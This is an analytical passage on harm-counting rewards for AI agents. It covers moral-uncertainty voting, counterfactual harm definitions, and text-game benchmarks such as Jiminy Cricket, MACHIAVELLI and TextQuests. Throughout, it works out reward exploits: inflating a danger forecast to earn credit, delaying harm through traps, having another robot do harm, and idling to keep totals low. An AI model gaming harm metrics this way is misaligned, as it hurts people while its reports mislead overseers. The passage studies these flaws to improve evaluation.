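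They therefore tried two voting methods meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the episode. It can cast them for or against any action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. *Variance voting* takes the choice of votes away from the learners. A theory's vote for an action is

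C × (Q − μ) / σ

where C is the credence, Q is the return that the theory expects from the action, μ is the average of Q over the available actions, and σ is the typical spread of Q across the situations the agent meets.

Nash voting was insensitive to stakes. In the classic version, both learners spent their whole budget every time, so the theory with the higher credence won whether the trolley was heading for two people or ten. But when an episode contained two trolley problems, and the learners didn't know how many people the second would involve, they saved some votes if the first had low stakes. Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In the double version, switching is tolerable under both theories when X is large, but apart from minor artifacts the agent only pushed the man or did nothing. It did sometimes switch if the learners had trained without knowing which theory they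 would face.

Variance voting did better on both points. We can show its sensitivity to stakes by reducing the classic problem to a single choice, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10 as in training. σ is then about 2.6 for the utilitarian score and 0.5 for the deontological one. Before weighting by credence, the utilitarian vote favors switching over doing nothing by (X − 1)/2.6, and the deontological vote favors doing nothing by 2. The agent therefore switches for ten people if the credence in utilitarianism is above 37%, but for two people the credence has to be above 84%.

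The doomsday version exposed a different flaw. Adding an option that neither theory would ever choose changed many of the agent's decisions from switching to doing nothing. In the single-choice calculation, the −300 raises the utilitarian σ from 2.6 to about 140, while the −10 raises the deontological σ only from 0.5 to 4.5. Much of each theory's vote now goes against doomsday, but the utilitarian share is far larger, so the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch for ten people rises from 37% to 78%. An agent with 60% credence would therefore save the ten if doomsday were not an option, but let the trolley hit them if it were.

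Deleting the doomsday option before the vote would work here, but not if a third theory with a little credence favored it. Nash voting doesn't have this flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no method avoids every such problem, because Arrow's theorem shows that a deterministic voting system can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result.

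All of these results come from trained agents, but with only one training run per condition. Where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the decision boundary they thought best represented the equilibrium. The broad patterns are credible, but the exact boundaries are less reliable.

### Does moral uncertainty curb extreme behaviour?

Ecoffet and Lehman claim that moral uncertainty can help curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following a single theory. The results for variance voting in the double version of the trolley problem support this claim, because at middling credences the agent neither pushes the man nor lets the trolley hit a crowd. The results for Nash voting don't, because the agent acts the same way whether a theory has 51% of the credence or 100%. The doomsday version is no evidence either way, since an agent following either theory alone would already reject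 doomsday.

Combining theories can produce an act that neither favours. In a fourth gridworld, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can reach the large man, and only the deontological score penalizes the lie. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories' estimates with ordinary Q-learning, the agent often lied to the guard and then left the man alone. The utilitarian estimate for lying included the benefit of the later push, which the deontological vote then blocked. Training the estimates on the agent's actual next actions, as variance voting normally does, almost eliminated this outcome.

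The adding method has a worse problem, which is that a theory the designers almost completely reject can decide what the robot does if its scores are large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. One collapsed person lies in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left. The utilitarian scores are the expected numbers of people left behind, −1 for going left and −2 for going right. The deontological scores are −10,000 for left and −1,000 for right, because this version of deontology treats rescuing the visible person as an almost absolute duty. If the designers have 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, the weighted totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

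Szabo and colleagues prove that no method is more vulnerable to this takeover than adding, and that ranking acts by their credence-weighted median score is immune. With only two theories, however, the median is the score from the theory with more credence, so the other theory has no effect, as in Nash voting. Variance voting would also send the robot left, because it rescales a gap of 9,000 points and a gap of 1 point to the same size. Szabo and colleagues object to rescaling because, they argue, some differences in stakes are real. For example, international law forbids torture whatever the consequences.

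So the limit on extremes comes from how the theories are combined. Uncertainty alone can encourage extremes by letting a barely credible theory determine the decision.

Nash voting may also allow a version of the manufactured emergency. Ecoffet and Lehman wonder whether one theory's learner could benefit by creating high-stakes situations for another theory's learner until it ran out of votes, but they didn't investigate this. For example, the utilitarian learner might keep voting for lies, which lose it no points, until the deontological learner had used up its votes opposing them and couldn't prevent the push. The tactic would use up the utilitarian learner's votes too, so it may not help. A repeated double trolley would be a natural test, but Nash voting was completely unstable there.

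### What each rule lets an agent do

If a reward counts only the harms an agent causes, the agent can let any other harm happen without penalty. In a trolley problem with ten people on the track, it leaves the switch alone and keeps a perfect score. If the reward counts all harms, the agent will commit any harm that lowers the total, such as pushing a large man onto the track to save two strangers. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents did both, depending on which moral theory carried more weight in their decisions.

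Whether either behaviour is an exploit depends on the hidden performance function. A utilitarian's function would count ten injuries where one was possible, so by that measure the idle agent failed. A deontologist of the kind in these experiments would say that the idle agent acted correctly and that the agent that pushed the man committed a serious wrong while its reward went up. More training would make each agent better at behaviour that one of these two views considers wrong.

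An agent can also get others to do harm for it. Suppose the program blames each injury on whoever acted last, and an agent that needs a clear corridor orders a second robot to shove people aside. The first agent's count of caused harms stays at 0. The two views largely agree here, since a utilitarian objects to the injuries and a deontologist who forbids shoving would normally also forbid ordering it. This exploit is theoretical.

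In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to rule out sacrificing one person for several by changing what counts as a harm. On their definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than a *default utility*, a baseline level of wellbeing, when another available act would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is the gap between the outcome and either the default or the better outcome, whichever gap is smaller. Their example is Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five dying patients. They argue that if the default is for everyone to stay in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

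This depends on what "current state" means for the patients. Let death be worth 0 and full health 1. If the patients' default is to die of their illness, their default utility is 0 and leaving Billy alone does them no harm. But if their default is to stay ill and alive, at 0.5, then each of them ends up 0.5 below that default when the operation would have cured them. The total harm of leaving Billy alone is then 2.5, compared with 1 for killing him, so minimizing harm would mean taking his organs.

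As a second safeguard, Beckers and colleagues penalize any policy under which the average harm to some listed group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. A group can be as small as one person. If the penalty is large, the hospital leaves Billy alone whenever some other policy harms no listed group disproportionately. If every policy harms some listed group disproportionately, the hospital goes back to comparing the sum of harms.

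### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the baseline an action instead of a level of wellbeing. They compare how well off a person is with how well off the same person would have been if the agent had taken a chosen *default action*:

h = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is what happened, y\* is an outcome the default action could have led to, U is the person's utility, and P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given everything that actually happened. The maximum keeps benefits in some cases from canceling harms in others.

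Their example is a disease that kills half of its untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, so counting deaths doesn't distinguish the treatments. But half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without it. Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1 relative to a default of no treatment, while Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.

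An agent can then maximize U − λh, where λ sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to fail to prevent one. In the classic trolley problem, with X people on the track and doing nothing as the default, doing nothing scores −X and switching scores −1 − λ, because switching harms the bystander. The agent therefore switches when X is greater than 1 + λ. At λ = 0 this is the utilitarian count, and at λ = 4 the agent switches only if more than five people are on the track. As λ grows, the agent's behaviour approaches the rule that counts only caused harms.

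Richens and colleagues also prove a result about objectives that depend only on the situation, the act and the outcome, which include ordinary harm counts. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that maximizing any such objective leads to needlessly harmful acts, even if the agent retrains. A designer could subtract extra points for deaths after Treatment 2, but the right number of points depends on how many of those patients would have died anyway, which can't be determined from the deaths alone.

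Much depends on which action is the default. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so scores better than one who gives Treatment 2. For the full objective, this is true only when λ is above 3, because no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. For a reward that consists only of the harm term, it is true with no such threshold. A rescue robot with that reward could leave everyone in the fire and lose no points.

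Richens and colleagues reply that whether an action causes harm depends on the default action it is compared with. If guidelines call for Treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and failing to treat harms the 30% of patients it would have saved. They leave the choice of default to the practitioner, so a reward designer has to make it.

The definition with a default utility compares an act with every alternative, so it doesn't require choosing one default action. Under this definition, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have been cured by Treatment 2, and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues object with the example of a drowning soldier. If his officer tries to rescue him, one sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer doesn't try, another will. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Because this definition lets us hold fixed the fact that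 the first sniper didn't fire, it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him.

A default of inaction causes problems when the victims would have been harmed anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so the harm comes to 0. An agent that measured harm this way could injure anyone who was about to be injured, without penalty. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result with a *path-specific* version, which leaves out the effect of the agent's act on what others do. This version holds the rebels' behaviour fixed. Since the rebels did not in fact attack, the refugees would have lived if the drone had done nothing, so the drone harmed them.

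But leaving out every effect that passes through others lets the agent in the corridor escape blame again, because the second robot's shoving is then held fixed too. The designer has to choose which effects to leave out, and causal structure alone doesn't determine which. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar from a man, which stops a second thief from taking two, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say that the thief harmed his victim, and many would say that the shooter didn't.

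### Counting harms avoided

A reward for harms avoided equals the number of harms forecast minus the number that occur. Suppose the forecast at the start of an episode is that 8 people will get hurt if the agent does nothing. If the agent acts and 3 people get hurt, it receives 5 points.

Now suppose the program updates its forecast during the episode and uses the latest one to calculate the reward. The agent first makes the situation more dangerous, which raises the forecast to 12, and then contains the danger so that only 4 people get hurt. It earns 12 − 4 = 8 points, although one more person was hurt than before. This exploit is theoretical, derived only from the subtraction.

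The agent gains credit by creating danger whenever it raises the forecast by more than it raises the final toll. The gain is the difference, here 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent only has to avert one of the injuries it has made likely to come out ahead. An extra penalty of 3 points for each person hurt would only cancel the gain in this example. The agent may not even need to create danger if it can make the forecast worse by setting off a few alarms. With a forecast of 12 and 3 people hurt, it earns 9 points.

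Three baselines give different credits:

| Course of events | Forecast fixed at the start | What inaction would have led to | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works at once, 3 hurt | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent raises the danger to 12, 4 hurt | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A storm raises the danger to 14, agent works, 9 hurt | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| The danger passes by itself, agent idle, nobody hurt | 8 | 0 | 0 |

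The agent can't manipulate a fixed forecast because the program makes it before the agent acts, but using it means the agent gains or loses points through luck. The latest forecast adjusts for the storm, but also for the agent's sabotage. It would be safe if the program also deducted points for every increase the agent caused, which would reduce the 8 points in the second row to 4.

The inaction baseline gives the right result in all four rows if the program can determine what would have happened had the agent done nothing. In a simulator, the program can rerun the episode with the same random events and an idle agent. Elsewhere, it has to predict the outcome, and any error in the prediction becomes an error in the reward.

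Even a correct total doesn't show whether the agent harmed anyone. The 5 points in the first row might mean that the agent spared 5 people, or that it spared 6 and hurt someone who had been in no danger. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so both cases give the same total. A separate term for harm would distinguish them.

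Another option is to measure the baseline without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that advise a human expert by narrowing down the possible answers. It counts a harm when an expert who was right alone would have been wrong with the system. (Richens and colleagues' definition instead takes the expert's actual result with the system and compares it with how the expert would have done alone.) The designer then looks for settings that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. The system can't inflate a baseline measured in its absence, though that baseline may go out of date like any fixed forecast.

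For reinforcement learning, Richens and colleagues propose recalculating harm at every step by comparing the agent's reward with the reward the default action would have earned in the same state. This method subtracts harm but gives no reward for avoiding it, so raising the forecast earns no credit. But it can miss delayed harms, as a stepwise inaction baseline does without rollouts. Suppose the reward falls by 1 point per injury and λ is 4. An agent that injures someone immediately loses 5 points, 1 for the injury and 4 for having caused it. If the agent instead sets a trap that springs two steps later, the default action would have earned the same reward on the step when it sets the trap. By the time the trap springs, the default action can't prevent the injury either. The harm term stays at 0 and the agent loses only 1 point, so an agent meant to be averse to causing harm has a reason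 to cause it with a delay. This result, too, was worked out on paper.

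## Harm counts in text games

Gridworlds contain only a few simple harms, because a programmer has to build each one into a small map. Text adventures contain many more, including theft, blackmail, kidnapping and murder. The player reads a description of a scene, chooses an action in words and reads what happens next. If people label the harmful events in advance, a program can add up the harm an agent does while it plays.

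Researchers have labelled harms in two large collections of text games, Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI. In both, they normally reward the agent with the game's own score and use the harm count mainly to evaluate the agent afterwards.

### Labels in the source code

Jiminy Cricket contains 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built it for their 2021 paper *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They had students spend six months learning Infocom's programming language, reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every line where something morally significant happens. The team then made the games print a hidden identifier whenever such an event occurs, so that a program can look up the event's label.

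A label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. For effects on others, the scale looks like this:

| Degree | Bad for others | Good for others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, torture | Saving a life |
| 2 | Theft, injury, killing an animal | Helping a person altruistically |
| 1 | Trespassing, lying, rudeness | Fixing things altruistically |

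A failed attempt counts one degree lower, but never below 1. An act counts as bad if it has any bad aspect, even when something else outweighs it, so killing a kidnapper to free a child would still add 3. When two annotators labelled the same 42 scenarios, they always agreed on the broad category and agreed on the degree 95% of the time. People can evidently apply the scheme consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that the degrees are right.

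The main harm score is the sum of the degrees of everything bad the agent does to others in an episode. Good deeds don't enter it. An agent that saves a life gets the same score as one that walks past, unless walking past has a label of its own. (Because the labels attach to the player's actions, the score is closer to a count of caused harms than to a count of all harms.)

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels for evaluation only. The agent earns the points that Infocom awarded for solving puzzles and advancing the story, or, in five games that lacked a score, points that the team added. These points are a poor guide to good behaviour. In walkthroughs written by human experts, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives no points for helping an old man. The experts took few unnecessary immoral actions,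 so a player who takes the direct route to a full score will do much of this harm.

### Half a million scenes

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is larger. It has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 scenes, and the player picks each action from a short list. Its labels cover three kinds of behaviour, as Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*:

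- *Ethical violations* come in thirteen types, including deception, killing, stealing, spying and breaking promises.
- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent's action lowers other characters' wellbeing.
- *Power* adds up the agent's physical impact, its money, its influence on others' wellbeing and its social influence.

Half a million scenes were too many for people to read closely, so Pan and colleagues used language models to label them and reported that the models did this better than human annotators. They combined labels from several experts to use as the standard for comparison. Crowdworkers also labelled scenes, and when Mujtaba and colleagues trained their own classifiers, they discarded the scenes on which the crowdworkers disagreed.

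How labels are added up matters as much as the labels themselves. Mujtaba and colleagues' formula adds 1 for each scene that contains any violation, so a scene with a white lie adds as much as a scene with a killing. *BELLS*, by Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), instead adds up all the violations in each scene. By definition, every killing also counts as physical harm, so it would add at least 2 to an unweighted sum, the same as two white lies.

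### An artificial conscience

Hendrycks and colleagues started with an existing agent called CALM, in which a language model suggests actions and a second network learns by Q-learning which of them lead to a higher game score. The agent trained for 15,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 actions. Since agents tend to get stuck near the beginning of these games, the team also started them 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along the expert walkthrough. This greatly increased the variety of labelled events the agents encountered.

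To this agent the team added what they call an artificial conscience, a language model trained on people's moral judgements of short everyday scenarios. It reads a sentence made of "I" and the proposed action, such as "I steal the lamp", and returns a score f for how immoral it is. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the program subtracts a constant k from the action's Q-value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k if f(a) > τ

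Here c is the situation and a is the action. With k set to 10, the subtraction effectively bans any action it applies to. This is *policy shaping*, which changes how the agent selects actions but not its reward. For comparison, the team tried reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. They also ran both methods with the games' true labels instead of the classifier.

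| Agent | Harm per episode | Completion (%) | Harm per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among suggested actions | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| NAIL, which follows hand-written rules | 2.59 | 0.88 | 2.96 |
| CALM, game score only | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CALM, classifier in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| CALM, classifier as a filter | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| CALM, true labels in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
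| CALM, true labels as a filter | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The classifier filter reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and total harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives these figures as 64% and 23 games, but its tables don't support them. When the filter used the true labels instead, hardly any harm remained, so a better classifier would have reduced harm much further. This classifier correctly answered only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions.

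All the trained agents completed less than 4% of the remaining game on average. The filter therefore worked on the kind of harm an agent does while wandering near its starting point. It is unclear whether it would also work on the long route to a full score, where some of the harm is required.

### The classifier as a filter or a reward

The size of the penalty probably explains the gap between the reward and filter methods better than classifier noise does. The gap is largest with the true labels, which contain no classifier error. A 0.5-point penalty in the reward won't stop an agent that can earn 5 points by stealing something, but the filter subtracts 10 from the Q-value, which usually outweighs the gain from a theft.

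The argument against putting a noisy classifier in the reward is that its mistakes become part of the return, so the agent learns to plan around them. A mistake in a filter affects only one choice. If the classifier wrongly flags "I cut the rope", the agent has to do something else, and it may lose progress if cutting the rope was the way forward.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 10% of harmless actions on a test set. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmless actions without regard to how the classifier scores them. At 0.5 points each, the false alarms cost it

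100 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 5 points

per episode. If it expects to earn fewer than 5 more points from the game and can end the episode early, for instance by getting itself killed, it does better to do so. It could also learn which commands never trigger an alarm, such as looking around or waiting, and spend the episode on those. Neither response protects anyone in the story. Under a filter the agent has no such motive, because carrying on costs it nothing.

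A classifier that adds reward for good deeds would be worse than a filter. If "I thank the guard" earned 0.5 points every time, an agent could thank the guard 100 times and collect 50 points. The boat that steps back and forth over the same arrow uses the same exploit, though here a language model would do the counting. A filter can't create such a loop because it never adds reward.

A filter doesn't protect against harms that the classifier misses. If the game rewards a theft that the classifier doesn't recognize, the agent will learn to steal under either method. The classifier also judges an action only by its wording, so it rates "I press the button" the same whether the button opens a door or floods a valley. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward shaping can take an action's consequences into account, and suggest combining the two methods.

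Noise can also make a filter perform worse. When the team subtracted the classifier's raw score, multiplied by 10, instead of applying a threshold, completion fell to 3.08% and harm rose to 2.42. The experiments show that noise matters, but nobody recorded an agent seeking out the classifier's mistakes for reward, an exploit that has been derived only in theory.

### Steering an agent after training

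Pan and colleagues also gave their MACHIAVELLI agents an artificial conscience. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) report in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that it improved the agents' record on ten of the thirteen violation types but worsened their record on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the classifier's training data didn't clearly label white lies and omissions as wrong. In some scenes, betraying someone may also have been the better option.

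Such a conscience works during training, so a designer who wants different priorities has to train the agent again. Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer an agent that had already learned to maximize its game score. They trained a separate classifier for each type of behaviour and mixed its preferences with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent(a) is the probability that the trained agent chooses action a, and P_classifier(a) is higher for actions less likely to involve the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the agent would attack with probability 0.9 and negotiate with probability 0.1, while the classifier gives 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of attacking falls to 0.55 at α = 0.5, and to 0.2 at α = 1, where only the classifier's probabilities count.

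They tested the method on ten games. In the table, violations are scaled so that a random agent scores 100, and points are a percentage of those available. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Agent | Points (%) | Violations | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Trained on game score | 29.7 | 162.1 | 5.5 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 3.8 |
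| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 6.4 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 8.0 |
| Language model, plain prompt | 12.8 | 103.6 | 8.1 |
| Language model, ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97.0 | 7.8 |
| Steered by true labels | 13.1 | 82.3 | 6.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering an agent after training produces more ethical behaviour than the conscience does. The steered agent does commit fewer violations in total, but the difference is small and its score is much lower. At α = 0.5, it loses almost half its points and commits more violations per point than the unsteered agent. The agent with the conscience commits far fewer per point than either. At α = 1, the steered agent scores no more than one that acts at random.

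These totals somewhat understate the method's effect on the behaviour it targets, because each agent was steered away from only one type of behaviour and the table averages over all of them. When intending harm was the target, its score fell from 171.5 to 47.1 at α = 1, and the figure per point fell from about 5.8 to 4.0. Deception fell from 141.8 to 64.6 when targeted, but the loss of points was proportionally larger. The unsteered agent's results also varied widely between games. Its killing score averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190, so a few games account for much of the comparison.

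The classifiers caught most violations but also raised many false alarms. For killing, the test data contained nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. The classifier found 94% of the killings, but its F1 score, which combines the share of killings found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.203. This implies that about one alarm in nine was correct. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms the lesser risk because they make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable for a filter, but if each alarm reduced the agent's reward, about eight in nine penalties for killing would be given for something else.

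A filter applied after training is also easy to reverse. When the team set the classifiers to favour violations, the killing score of the agent with the artificial conscience rose from 102 to 163 at α = 0.8.

### Adding up degrees

Once a program has labelled the harms, it has to combine them, but adding them up assumes that the labels measure how much worse one harm is than another. The degrees in Jiminy Cricket are *ordinal*, meaning they rank acts by seriousness but don't measure the distance between them. Killing is worse than theft, and theft is worse than trespassing, but the numbers 1, 10 and 1,000 would express this order as well as 1, 2 and 3.

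The choice makes no difference when comparing two single acts. It matters for sums:

| Conduct | Degrees 1, 2, 3 | Degrees 1, 10, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One killing | 3 | 1,000 |
| Two thefts | 4 | 20 |
| Four trespasses | 4 | 4 |

An agent that steals twice or walks into four rooms without permission scores worse under the published sum than one that commits one murder. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that others could weight the degrees differently, for example by counting acts as bad as murder 100 times as heavily as acts like theft.

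One of their own comparisons would then reverse. Besides the classifier based on everyday moral judgements, they tested one that estimates how pleasant a situation is. The pleasantness classifier left a higher harm total, 2.44 against 1.90, but a lower figure for acts of degree 3 alone, 0.040 against 0.054. If these figures are sums of degrees like the others, and a killing counts as 200 while a theft stays at 2, the pleasantness classifier does slightly better, with a total of about 5.1 against 5.4.

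Such a reversal is weak grounds for switching classifiers. Acts of degree 3 were so rare, about one in 55 episodes with one classifier and one in 75 with the other, that chance could explain the difference. In general, when some acts are weighted heavily, a few events can determine the result. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting each degree separately, so that readers can decide how to weigh thefts against deaths.

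One kind of violation can also replace another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in a scene. Lying to a guard is much less serious than killing him, but a count of scenes with violations is the same either way.

### Low harm through inactivity

A harm total can only go up. Let dₜ be the degree of harm at step t, which is 0 when nothing bad happens. The expected harm over an episode of N steps is

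H = E[d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N]

No term in H is negative, so H can't be below 0, and an agent that stops before acting gets exactly 0. Any policy with some chance of causing a labelled harm has a higher H. An agent that only minimizes expected harm therefore has no reason to play, and if every way of continuing carries some risk, it stops at once. In a game it can't leave, it can wait until time runs out. In MACHIAVELLI, where it has to choose a listed action, it would look for the least harmful path to an ending. This favors short paths, much as a constant negative reward on every step does.

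Adding the game score gives the agent a reason to continue, but only up to a point. Data on newer models can be used to estimate that point. *TextQuests*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), tested large language models on the same 25 Infocom games and measured progress by story checkpoints instead of the original score. Without hints, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 37.8% progress and a harm total of 17.2 after 500 steps. After 800 steps, it averaged 41.2% progress and a harm total of 26.2.

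Suppose an agent with these prospects maximizes progress minus λ times harm, and can decide only when to stop. The last 300 steps add 3.4 points of progress and 9.0 of harm, so they are worth playing only if λ is below about 0.38. The first 500 steps are worth playing if λ is below about 2.2. At λ = 1, the agent would stop after 500 steps with a value of 20.6, compared with 15.0 after 800, and at λ = 3 it would not start at all.

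No published agent was trained only to minimize harm in these games, so the exploit of stopping at once is still theoretical. The experiments show a milder version, in which agents that achieve little also do little harm. In Jiminy Cricket, the random agent's total harm is less than a fifth of the expert's. Choosing between them by total harm would select the random agent, which completes less than 1% of the game. Picking the agent with the lowest total optimizes the count even if no agent was trained on it.

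Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether their filter had merely made the agent less active. They calculated how much harm each agent had done, and how much progress it had made, after any given number of actions. Harm built up at a nearly constant rate, while most of the progress came early. An unfiltered agent can therefore lower its harm by stopping sooner, but the filtered agent did better than an unfiltered agent stopped at any point. This is good evidence that the filter changed what the agent did, as well as how much it did.

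Some games differ from the average. In *Ballyhoo*, a mystery set in a circus, the filter lowered harm by 9%, from 3.36 to 3.07, and completion by 59%, from 2.47% to 1.01%. The agent therefore did more than twice as much harm for each percent of the game it completed. Completion was so low in every condition that it's hard to say whether the filter blocked something essential or the agent got stuck.

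For the steered agents in MACHIAVELLI, low activity is harder to rule out. Mujtaba and colleagues note that agents sometimes loop between scenes, which makes some runs longer than others, but their results tables give points and violations without the number of scenes visited. The steered agents earned far fewer points, but we can't tell how much of the drop in violations came from having fewer opportunities to commit them.

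### Dividing by progress

The obvious remedy is to divide harm by progress. Suppose one agent completes 2% of a game with a harm total of 4, and another completes 10% with a total of 12. The first has the lower total, but it causes 2 units of harm per percent completed while the second causes 1.2, so the second looks better by this measure.

The random agent and the expert are a real example of this reversal. The random agent causes less harm per episode than the expert (2.75 units versus 14.12) but more per percent of the game completed (3.12 versus 0.14). Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the ratio because an agent that gets further may have to do more harm along the way.

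The ratio of harm to completion is unreliable when completion is negative or close to zero. In *Starcross*, the CALM agent finished slightly below its starting score, with a completion of −0.09%, and had a harm total of 10.76, the highest of any trained agent in any game. Dividing harm by completion gives about −120, which would rank it as the least harmful agent in the study. The team leaves out the ratio where average progress isn't positive. When completion is just above zero, the ratio is defined, but tiny changes in score change it greatly.

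When harm is divided by progress, an agent that makes enough progress can get a low ratio despite doing a lot of harm. An agent that finishes a game with a harm total of 40 has a ratio of 0.4. One that completes 2% with a total of 1 has a ratio of 0.5, which looks worse, though it may only have told a single lie. If a designer trained an agent to minimize the ratio, each additional percent of progress would make the harm it had already done count for less. The ratio measures harm per unit of progress, which is useful only to someone who has already decided that the progress is worth having.

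Swoboda and Lauwaert report that some achievements in MACHIAVELLI are themselves immoral. To earn one called "Kill a Wish", the player must be very mean to a child. Dividing violations by achievements would give the agent credit for earning it. GPT-4 behaved better with an ethical prompt than without one on every measure except deception, and it behaved best when the prompt also told it not to care about achievements.

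### Language models on the same games

Language models get much further in the Infocom games than CALM did, so their results are a better test of whether low harm goes with low progress. Phan and colleagues gave each model up to 500 steps per game, once without hints and once with Infocom's official hint booklets. They didn't train any of the models on the harm count. These are some of the results:

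| Model | Progress, no hints (%) | Harm | Progress, hints (%) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 17.2 | 70.0 | 21.8 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 18.7 | 60.4 | 17.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 19.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

Of the 22 models, Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm total in both conditions and also made the least progress. Without hints, it caused about 1.5 units of harm per percent of progress, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5. Unlike the agent in the derivation, Scout didn't stop early, but a ranking by total harm would still put it first even though it made the least progress.

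However, harm doesn't rise in fixed proportion to progress. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made equal progress, but Grok 4 caused over 60% more harm. With hints, o3 made nearly twice as much progress and caused slightly less harm. A player who knows the solution presumably spends less time trying things out on other characters.

Phan and colleagues say total harm suits comparisons between runs of equal length, and they recommend dividing it by the number of steps when lengths differ. GPT-5's total rose by half between 500 and 800 steps, but its rate hardly changed, from 0.034 to 0.033 per step. Over the same interval, the total for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 15.9 to 39.8, while its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%. Its harm rate over those last 300 steps was two and a half times its rate over the first 500.

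But an agent can lower its rate of harm per step by wasting time. If it does 12 units of harm in 200 steps and then waits for another 200, its rate falls from 0.06 to 0.03, though the people it harmed are no better off. Dividing harm by progress instead of steps removes that incentive, and it would be sensible to report both rates.

The models could return to any earlier point in a game, as human players do with saved games, and try something else. Progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints a model reaches at any time, while harm is the sum over all its actions. So if a model kills a character, restores the game and then finds a peaceful solution, the killing still counts. If it kills the character again after restoring, it adds another 3 to its harm score, although the story contains only one victim. The score is therefore wrong as a measure of how the characters fare at the end,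 though it makes sense as a measure of what the model is willing to try.

The Center for AI Safety now compares commercial models on a public dashboard whose tests include TextQuests harm and MACHIAVELLI. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model at the time, with an average of 33.6 across the tests. If such an average uses harm totals without adjusting for progress, a model can rank higher by playing badly.

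### Harm that the game requires

Neither ratio shows how much of the harm an agent could have avoided. Dorn and colleagues collected 200 runs of a language model on MACHIAVELLI, prompting it to behave ethically in half of them and as unethically as possible in the other half. Within the same game, the unethical prompt usually led to a higher harm total, but the totals depended heavily on the game. In *Death Collector*, few of the options were harmless. Dorn and colleagues conclude that an evaluator needs to know whether the agent took the best or the worst option available, so the harm total again has to be compared with a baseline.

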